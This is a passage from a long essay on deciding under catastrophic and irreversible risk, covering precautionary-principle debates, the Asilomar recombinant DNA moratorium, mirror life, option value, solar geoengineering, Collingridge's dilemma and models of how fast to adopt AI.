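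Nordhaus was right that the theorem does not show that any actual risk is infinitely bad, but Weitzman's reply also seems right. Every row in the table above has a finite expected loss, yet the developer's threshold falls from 10% to 1.6% as she includes larger disasters. She should at least state the largest disaster she included.

### Small risks that add up

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible losses such as human extinction. They argue that people accept small risks of ruin one at a time, and that these add up. If each exposure independently carries a probability *q* of ruin, the chance of ruin over *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses their example of a one in 10,000 risk.

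| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

There is good reason to judge a policy by the combined risk of everything it would permit, because small risks add up. If a society expects to release 1,000 technologies that could each cause ruin, and wants the total chance of ruin to stay below 1%, each may carry a risk of only about one in 100,000.

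But Taleb and colleagues go further and conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That doesn't follow from the calculation. The total risk approaches certainty only if the exposures continue and the risk from each one does not shrink fast enough. If the risk began at one in 10,000 and halved with each exposure, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. A society might reduce the risk in a similar way by learning from each release, or it might take one necessary risk and then stop.

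Their other argument is that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely harmful, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Nordhaus's asteroid is also an objection to this argument. In addition, if releasing and abandoning a technology both carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, so the argument cannot be used to choose between a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and a one-in-two chance.

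Taleb and colleagues try to keep their precautionary principle from forbidding everything by limiting it to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because an accident would be terrible but local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because modified genes might spread through wild plants and because so many people eat the same crops. The distinction between local and spreading harm is useful even if they misapplied it. Their argument fits gene drives, which biologists design to spread, much better than it fits corn, which barely survives without farmers.

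"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" dismisses the reply that modified crops might prevent famine as a "deceitful strategy", and compares it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The paper also argues that better farm policy could reduce hunger without the crops, but some other technology might have no such alternative.

### The precautionary principle

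Governments and activists had adopted precautionary principles long before this debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two most common versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that incomplete scientific proof does not justify delaying cost-effective protection of the environment when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and requires examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

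The Rio version rules out the bad argument that the developer need not test her technology merely because nobody has proved it dangerous. But she could still release it untested on the grounds that a test would cost too much, and the declaration provides no standard for how much is too much. Under a strict reading of the Wingspread version, she may not release it until she has shown that it is safe.

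Daniel Steel describes a dilemma for the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Critics call the weak version of the principle trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version incoherent, because precautions can be dangerous too.

It is a little unfair to call the principle trivial. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators often ignored warnings because the proof was incomplete, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. An obvious principle can still be worth writing into a treaty if people keep violating it. The charge of incoherence is more serious.

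### When every option might be catastrophic

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and repeated it in *Precautions & nature* (2008). Applied to the developer, it has five premises:

1. Nobody should choose an option that might lead to a catastrophe without strong evidence that it won't.
2. Releasing the technology might lead to a catastrophe.
3. Abandoning it might also lead to one, for example if a pandemic begins that the technology would have stopped.
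4. There isn't strong evidence against either possibility.
5. The developer has to release or abandon the technology sooner or later.

It follows that she may not do anything. This conclusion is absurd but the reasoning is valid, so a defender of the strong principle has to reject one of the premises.

Some defenders limit the first premise to threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence. This excludes wild speculation, such as the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. But as Steel points out, the change fails whenever the danger from the precaution also meets the minimum. If there is enough evidence for both the danger from the technology and the danger of the pandemic, the developer still can't use the principle to decide what to do.

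Others distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. On this view, releasing a dangerous technology is worse than letting a pandemic happen, so the first premise does not cover the choice to abandon the technology. This argument may work for a private developer, but it works badly for a government, because a ban is itself an act, and the people who would die because of it could object that the government was harming them.

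The philosopher Per Sandin suggested looking only at the danger that matters in a given context. A surgeon who prescribes preventive antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics. Ignoring it would repeat the mistake Sunstein attributes to supporters of the principle, which is noticing only one danger at a time.

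In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) proved two theorems showing that no version of the principle can meet a short list of conditions on rational choice when a decision may be fatal. Roughly, he took the principle to mean that people should always prefer the option less likely to be fatal. One of his conditions was that a big enough increase in the chance of a good outcome can make up for a tiny increase in the chance of a fatal one.

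An example shows why these conflict. Suppose the developer can choose between an option with a large benefit and a 1% chance of catastrophe, and one with no benefit and a 0.9999% chance of catastrophe. Under this version of the principle, she has to give up the whole benefit to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Harsanyi objected to maximin for a similar reason.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputed the argument. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, answered that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof, and Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson still had not shown the principle to be incoherent. So they disagree about whether the proof's conditions are fair. Someone who thinks that no benefit can compensate for a higher chance of extinction will reject the condition that conflicts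 with the principle. But she can't avoid the proof by saying that the probabilities are unknown, because *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to deep uncertainty and to outcomes that people can't compare on a single scale.

### Attempts to repair the principle

Defenders of precaution disagree about which decision rule to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake may be dying and nobody knows why. Adding a chemical might save it, but the chemical harms the animals that drink there. The example assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to animals.

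| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the precautionary choice is to do nothing, since its worst outcome is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Under minimax regret, it is to add the chemical, which falls short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

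The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed using maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold (unknown probabilities, little interest in further gains, and unacceptable risks in the other options) and the threats are realistic. This avoids the absurd results in Harsanyi's examples, but Steel objects that it makes the choice too easy. If a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a possible catastrophe, almost any decision rule will favor it. The choice is hard when precaution is expensive or might fail.

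Another philosopher, Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, argues for several precautionary principles for different situations. Her principle for catastrophes calls for precautions that do not themselves threaten to cause a catastrophe. Steel doubts that a collection of principles is stable, since something must explain why all of them count as precautionary.

His own solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the threat. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and proportionality imposes two requirements. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the precaution with the smaller costs and side effects among those that are consistent.

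To compare these repairs, suppose that *p* is 5% and that abandoning the technology leaves a 3% chance of a pandemic it would have prevented. The pandemic would be as bad as a dangerous release, and it would not begin during the year of testing. If the developer waits, there is a 2.5% chance that the technology is dangerous and the test misses it. There is also a 2.5% chance that the test catches the danger, in which case she abandons the technology and faces the 3% chance of a pandemic.

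| Option | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Release now | 5% |
| Wait and test | about 2.6% |
| Abandon | 3% |

Gardiner's conditions don't hold here, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. His rule therefore provides the developer with no guidance, which is still better than contradictory guidance. Hartzell-Nichols's principle rules out all three options, but it gives the developer a reason to look for a fourth, such as stockpiling vaccines against the pandemic. If no safer option exists, her principle doesn't help the developer either.

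Steel's approach can produce an answer. A version that forbids any option with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe would forbid everything, so it fails the consistency test. A version with a limit of 2.8% allows waiting and forbids the other two options. But the only obvious reason to choose 2.8% is that it separates waiting from them, and the developer could have compared the three percentages without the principle.

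When the probabilities are unknown, Steel's approach can still compare how good the evidence for each danger is. One danger might have clear precedents while the other depends on a mechanism that nobody has observed, and a suitable standard of evidence would count only the first. This helps, but it favors familiar dangers over new ones, which is a problem for a principle meant for new technology. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, none of the repairs removes the need to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

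Whether better probability estimates would reassure a cautious person depends on why they are cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes aversion to ambiguity, which makes people pessimistic when they lack precise probabilities, from avoidance of risk, which makes them give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the chances. Better estimates would reassure someone who is cautious only because of ambiguity, but someone who avoids risk might still accept a lower expected value in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster.

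### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that precaution could make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies discover what is dangerous mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has shown it to be harmless also prevents people from learning how to reduce harm. It keeps older and perhaps worse dangers in place, and it uses up wealth that would help people survive whatever goes wrong. Wildavsky thought societies should anticipate the dangers they understand well and prepare for the rest by building a general ability to recover, which he called resilience.

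This nearly reverses the precautionary principle, because it recommends less anticipation when uncertainty is greater. It is persuasive for most technologies. Early surgery, aviation and electricity killed people, and engineers and doctors made them safer largely by studying what had gone wrong, so nobody could have written today's aviation rules in 1903.

But trial and error requires that somebody survive the error and be able to change course. Taleb and colleagues make this point in their defense of precaution, arguing that local failures, unlike global ones, provide information that people can use to improve a technology. Wildavsky's method also fails if people survive but cannot undo the damage, as might happen if a harmful organism spread everywhere.

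His argument still applies to anything researchers can try on a small scale. They should therefore look for a way to make the first mistakes small before deciding whether to forbid or release a technology. Biologists did this in the 1970s.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in rodents with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

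In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on the kinds of experiment that most worried them. These would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that was stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The safeguards were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still advised against a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biological research, issued similar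 guidelines in 1976.

The agency began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as the evidence became more reassuring. In one set of experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

Precaution was practical because it was narrow and brief. The moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment, and the most important pause lasted only about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, no patients were waiting for a finished product, and a single agency could withhold money from many of the scientists who might have ignored the rules. Graded containment also let researchers learn from experiments before relaxing the safeguards, which is roughly what Wildavsky wanted.

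James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the affair and thought the fears had been baseless. The fears do seem to have been exaggerated, but the biologists could not have known this in 1974, and finding out more safely was well worth a few months' delay. The outcome does not show that the moratorium prevented a disaster, or that a much longer or broader pause would do as little harm.

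### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse this. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and some laboratories have aimed to build a mirror cell.

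In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they also published a 299-page technical analysis, and that several of them had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the scientists argued that one that was robust enough might still survive and spread through people, animals and plants. They thought that making one was "at least a decade away".

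The danger of mirror organisms remains unproven, because nobody has observed one. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article in Russian about the case for a ban, British government science advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

By 2026 the warning had spread well beyond the original group. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios. In July, RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating them. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes RAND's reasoning that waiting to write rules until after the first successful experiment would not work, because containment might already be impossible by then. RAND recommended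 that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers because it considered secrecy impractical and destabilizing. In September, specialists in synthetic biology and biosecurity met in Singapore to discuss the problem.

In October, three researchers proposed a way to detect mirror cells by attaching fluorescent dyes to them and measuring a property of the emitted light. News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a "mirror" cell from a normal one?* stresses that the method is untested and that mirror cells don't exist yet. A working detector would be useful, but it would not provide a way to remove mirror bacteria found in the wild.

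Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, researchers cannot be confident that a dangerous mirror bacterium would behave like a harmless version built first. They could build a weakened one that depends on artificial nutrients, but doing so would also teach people most of what they need to build a hardier one. They can still study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules before taking the irreversible step of creating an organism. Wildavsky's advice is probably most useful for this kind of research.

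Precaution would sacrifice little here, mainly because scientists can get most of the expected benefits without mirror organisms. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because ordinary enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so they last longer in the body. The proposed restrictions would still let chemists make these molecules. Mirror bacteria might produce them more cheaply, but no patient or industry depends on such bacteria today.

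This is very close to the case Gardiner described. The probability is unknown, the threat is realistic, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and we would lose little by giving up mirror organisms. In the release example, suppose that a successful release is worth 1, a delayed one is worth 0.9, and a disaster is worth minus a million. If the test again catches half of all dangers, the developer should abandon the technology whenever *p* is above about two in a million, so she doesn't need to know whether it is 1% or 20%.

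Steel might call this an easy case, and in a sense it is, but capable scientists worked toward mirror life for years before they recognized it as one. A principle that makes people look for such cases can therefore be valuable even if it adds nothing to expected-value reasoning once they have found one. It also helps that they looked early, because restraint will become harder if companies come to depend on mirror organisms or if better tools let many more laboratories build them. Frontier AI is already past that stage, since more than a billion people use AI and any delay would postpone benefits that many of them want.

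## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

A developer can't take back a technology once she releases it, but if she waits, she can still release it next year. Waiting therefore has an advantage that a comparison of benefits and dangers can easily miss. Economists call it option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Arrow and Fisher first worked out the value of waiting to learn for the case of wilderness, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that a planner could either develop or preserve, when nobody yet knew how valuable it was in its natural state. They showed that the chance to find out adds to the value of preserving it, even if the planner cares only about expected value.

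OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the reasoning with a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest forever is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it for farmland later is worth 140 in either case. A planner who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, while one who commits today to preserving it forever gets 320 or 60.

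In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result for a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who act as if each uncertain quantity were certain to equal its average make irreversible decisions too often. He called this the irreversibility effect.

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied the idea to companies. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. A company that could build a factory has a similar option, and building uses it up, so the company should count the value of the lost option as part of the factory's cost.

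In one of the book's examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory today has an expected net value of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a higher expected net value of about $773.

### The release example again

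If *p* is 5%, a developer who had to choose between releasing the technology now and never releasing it would release it. The table also includes the plans that involve waiting.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Abandon | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 35.5 |
| Release now | 45 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of all dangers | 60.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 85.5 |

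With a perfect test, she gets 90 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, so with a 95% chance of safety her expected payoff is 85.5. The half-reliable test prevents a loss of 1,000 in 2.5% of cases, which adds 25 to the 35.5 she would expect from waiting and learning nothing.

Economists measure this advantage in two ways, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes. Quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, which here is 25. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the amount by which the best plan beats the best now-or-never choice, which here is 60.5 − 45, or 15.5. The two differ by the 9.5 she expects to lose because the benefits arrive late. If she knew only that learning was worth 25, she would still have to compare that with the loss from delay.

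The same test is worth more to her when she is less sure what to do. At a *p* of 1%, the test adds only 5 and the delay subtracts 9.9, so she should release without waiting. The test's value peaks at about 41 when *p* is about 8%, because without the test she would then be indifferent between releasing a year late and abandoning the technology.

Irreversibility matters just as much as uncertainty. Suppose she could limit the loss by recalling the technology if it proved dangerous. At a *p* of 5%, if a recall kept the loss below 380, she would do better to release at once and collect the benefits early than to wait for the half-reliable test.

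The size of option value evidently has to be worked out case by case, and there are few estimates of it in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It was much larger in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that giving up a year in which to learn more would cost them over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

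### When waiting gains nothing

A delay has no option value if no information arrives, or if nobody would act on it. If the developer's managers would release the technology even after it failed the test, waiting is worth only 35.5, the same as waiting and learning nothing. Waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 38% chance that they would hold the technology back after a failed test. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that an AI company will act on bad news, though a company under more pressure might not.

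A test can also make no difference to a cautious developer's decision. At a *p* of 20%, a technology that passes the half-reliable test still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would be worth about −31. She should abandon it whether it passes or fails, so she has no reason to run the test.

Proposals to pause a technology should include a plan for learning something and acting on it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Most of the pause's option value would have come from the protocols. If nobody had written or followed them, the developers would have faced much the same choice six months later.

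### When the prospect of learning favors boldness

The release example is all-or-nothing, since she can't release half of the technology. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that in such cases the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible choice more attractive, because only someone who has kept her options open can use the information.

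But people often choose how much of something to do, and then the prospect of better information can justify doing either more or less today. Epstein's condition concerns how the value of doing slightly more today depends on what people will believe once the information arrives. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, because people end up surer one way or the other. If that raises the average value of doing slightly more today, people should do more, and if it lowers the average, they should do less. Mathematically, the value is a convex function of later beliefs in the first case and a concave one in the second. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

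Farmland that a planner could pave for highways meets the condition for caution. If the planner learns that farmland is valuable, an extra acre of it is worth a lot. If the planner learns that highways are more valuable, the planner can still pave the acre, so keeping it until then adds nothing but does no further harm. Because good news raises the extra acre's value and bad news can't push it below zero, better information makes it worth preserving more land.

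The prospect of learning can also make a person save less and spend more now, even though money spent today can't be recovered. If she will soon learn which investments are good, she has a reason to save more so that she can invest in them. But better investment decisions will also make her richer later, so she has less need to save. In Epstein's model, the second effect is stronger for anyone whose relative risk aversion is above 1. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer.

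Similarly, a country that expected to discover a good remedy within ten years could reasonably accept more exposure to a technology's dangers today, because it would be better able to cope later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the usual case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, for instance whenever information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. The case for caution fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, which fits the example of the saver.

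These exceptions don't help a developer whose only choices are to release everything or nothing. But Epstein also assumed that information arrives regardless of what people do. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, even an all-or-nothing choice may favor going ahead, provided they survive any harm it causes.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors acting early and one that favors waiting. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that delays cuts can't easily undo the damage. But a company that replaces its power plants to reduce emissions can't recover the money if climate change turns out to be mild. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) calls the first kind a "sunk benefit" of acting early, to be weighed against the sunk costs of regulation.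 *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same conflict as a choice between emitting too little today and investing too little in pollution control.

Economists have reached different conclusions about which effect is stronger, because the answer depends on how long the equipment lasts and how bad the damage could be. A policy that is easy to reverse reduces the conflict. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* reports model results in which a temporary carbon tax may work better than a permanent one.

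Holding back a technology can also close off options. An engineering team may break up, a launch window may pass, or a competitor may release the technology before the developer decides. People who die while a vaccine is on hold can't benefit from it later, and those deaths limit how long a delay can be justified.

The possibility of losing an opportunity by waiting is not by itself a good enough reason to rush. In the release example, suppose the opportunity might disappear during the year of testing, leaving the developer with 0. At a *p* of 5%, waiting is still better than releasing if the chance of this is below about 26%. With a perfect test, the threshold is about 47%.

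Some ways of abandoning a technology are also easier to reverse than others. At a *p* of 20%, the half-reliable test is useless to her, but a perfect one would make waiting worth 72. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that someone will invent a perfect test within the year, it is worth paying up to about 7 to keep her plans and staff. She should shelve the technology instead of destroying it, unless someone might steal the plans and use them.

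### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a hard case because both using it and refusing to use it could be irreversible. In the most widely discussed version, aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

A program that cools the planet with stratospheric particles could become hard to stop safely, even though the particles fall out within a couple of years. They only mask warming, and carbon dioxide would keep building up if emissions continued. If a program had been masking a full degree of warming and suddenly stopped, most of that degree would return within a decade or two, which scientists call termination shock. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adapt than they have now. To avoid this,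 governments would have to keep the program going or wind it down slowly, possibly over more than a century.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine, who study geoengineering, argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than it sounds, because the cooling would last for some months after an interruption and several countries could probably restart the program in that time. This is a fair point about accidental interruptions, but the program would still have to continue for just as long.

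Waiting for better evidence before cooling the planet can also have permanent effects. Warming in the meantime can drive species extinct and set off the loss of ice sheets, and cooling the planet fifty years later would not bring back the species or quickly rebuild the ice.

Learning before committing is also harder than in the release example. A small experiment can show how particles behave in the stratosphere, but not how a global program would affect the monsoon. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that natural climate variation is so large that a clear test would require nearly full-scale use for about ten years. By then much of the commitment would already exist.

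Critics also worry that research on solar geoengineering will weaken the political will to cut emissions, or create a group of people with an interest in using what they have built. Partly because of such objections, a Harvard team gave up its plan for a small balloon experiment in 2024 without making a flight. Cancelling the experiment may have helped keep open the option of cutting emissions, but it also left the team with less information about geoengineering.

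Option value applies to both sides of this decision. It supports computer modeling and better observation of volcanic eruptions, which can improve the decision without committing anyone to a cooling program. Cutting emissions is even better, because it reduces both the damage from not starting a program and the warming that a program would have to mask. If governments did start one, they could keep the cooling small enough that stopping would do little harm, although they would also learn less from it.

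### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, other products rely on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Leaded gasoline, one of his examples, shows how long this can take. American companies began selling it in 1923. Over the following decades, oil companies built refineries around lead and carmakers designed engines to suit it. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, did so in 2021. People were only partly ignorant of the danger early on, because several public health experts had warned about lead poisoning by 1925. These experts had good reasons for concern but no proof, and the industry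 would not change without proof.

*Radical Optionality* describes the same dilemma for governments that want to regulate AI. Acting too early may stifle useful work or lock in bad rules, but acting too late may leave them unable to govern the technology effectively. The paper recommends that governments start building now the capacity to govern AI. This is sensible because expert staff and access to information are useful whichever rules turn out to be needed, and they help governments respond faster when a problem is discovered.

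Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect early and correct cheaply, since he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. In the release example, immediate release was better than waiting if a recall could keep the loss below 380. A developer who relies on this has to show that she would notice the danger while a recall could still keep the loss below that level. She also has to resist making customers more dependent on the technology in the meantime, which may be difficult because dependent customers are profitable.

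### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled the problem for a technology such as AI that could spread through the whole economy. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster begins at an unknown time.
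- When it begins, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Some of them can switch back and avoid the damage, but others are stuck.
- People learn just by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that there won't be one, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

Let μ be the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would begin if it is, and η the chance that a sector can't switch back. A planner who maximizes expected output should let a sector adopt the technology when

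this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with it)

The loss is the damage plus the output that the old technology would have produced. At first μ is high and the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so few or no sectors should adopt it. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain rises. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt first, and under fairly weak conditions adoption eventually speeds up.

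In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman used an initial μ of 20% and assumed that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, leave half of the sectors stuck, and cause damage worth one to five times the output of the sector it hit. If the new technology's productivity grew by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under their formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years.

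If productivity grew by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because a more powerful technology also does more damage. Faster growth also shifts more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a delay now sacrifices a smaller share of it.

The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right side of the formula. Every sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, even with a 20% chance of disaster. If only 5% of sectors were unable to switch back, instead of half, full adoption in the slower-growth example should take about 15 years instead of 40. Regulators could therefore gain a lot by making AI easier to remove, for example by requiring hospitals and power companies to keep a working alternative.

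In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe.

They advise caution about their conclusions, and the figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. In the model, years without a disaster are strong evidence of safety. After 20 of them, μ falls from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster took 200 years to appear on average, the same 20 years would lower μ only to about 18%. The model also confines the damage to sectors that use the technology, whereas a catastrophe could hit everyone.

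The most disputed assumption is that people learn just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm becomes visible only through use. He reports results for the first of two periods, comparing each kind of learning with a case in which nobody can learn.

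| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists may adopt more |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists don't change |

An optimist would adopt the technology even if she could learn nothing about it, and a pessimist would not. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 but also does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should refuse AI if the chance of harm is above 33%, so one who puts the chance at 40% is a pessimist. She should still try it if using it would show whether it is harmful and she could then withdraw it. She expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but she has a 60% chance of finding it safe and gaining 0.9 in the second.

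A pessimist may have a reason to experiment even when adoption is irreversible. If the chance of harm is 35%, she should adopt the technology in about 46% of its possible uses, and extend it to the rest if no harm appears. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a related argument for small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit it. Releasing a technology in stages is based on the same idea.

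Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is strong for these, because laboratory tests are bad at predicting how millions of people will use a product, and society can usually recover from the first cases. Like Wildavsky's case for trial and error, it is much weaker for an irreversible catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is stronger there, provided researchers can learn something useful in the meantime.

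## Plans meant to work across many possible futures

A developer who waits to learn also needs a plan for using what she learns. Engineers who build reservoirs and flood walls face this problem because their structures last for decades, and nobody can predict the climate they will face or the population they will serve. Under such deep uncertainty, the engineers and their advisers look for a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many possible futures though it may not be the best in any of them.

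### Robust decision making

Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making, which RAND developed around 2000, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people making the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
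2. Analysts run a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The decision-makers consider what it would cost to remove those weaknesses. They then accept the plan or revise it and begin again.

In 2007 a water agency in Southern California used the method to check a plan it had made two years earlier without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the original estimate, which the agency counted as failure. The high costs appeared only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of it soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

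RAND then tested an adaptive version. The agency would take the same first steps, but every five years it would compare projected supply with demand and act if the gap had passed a set limit. This reduced failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 scenarios. Both adaptive results are a little optimistic, since the simulated agency always checks on time and always responds.

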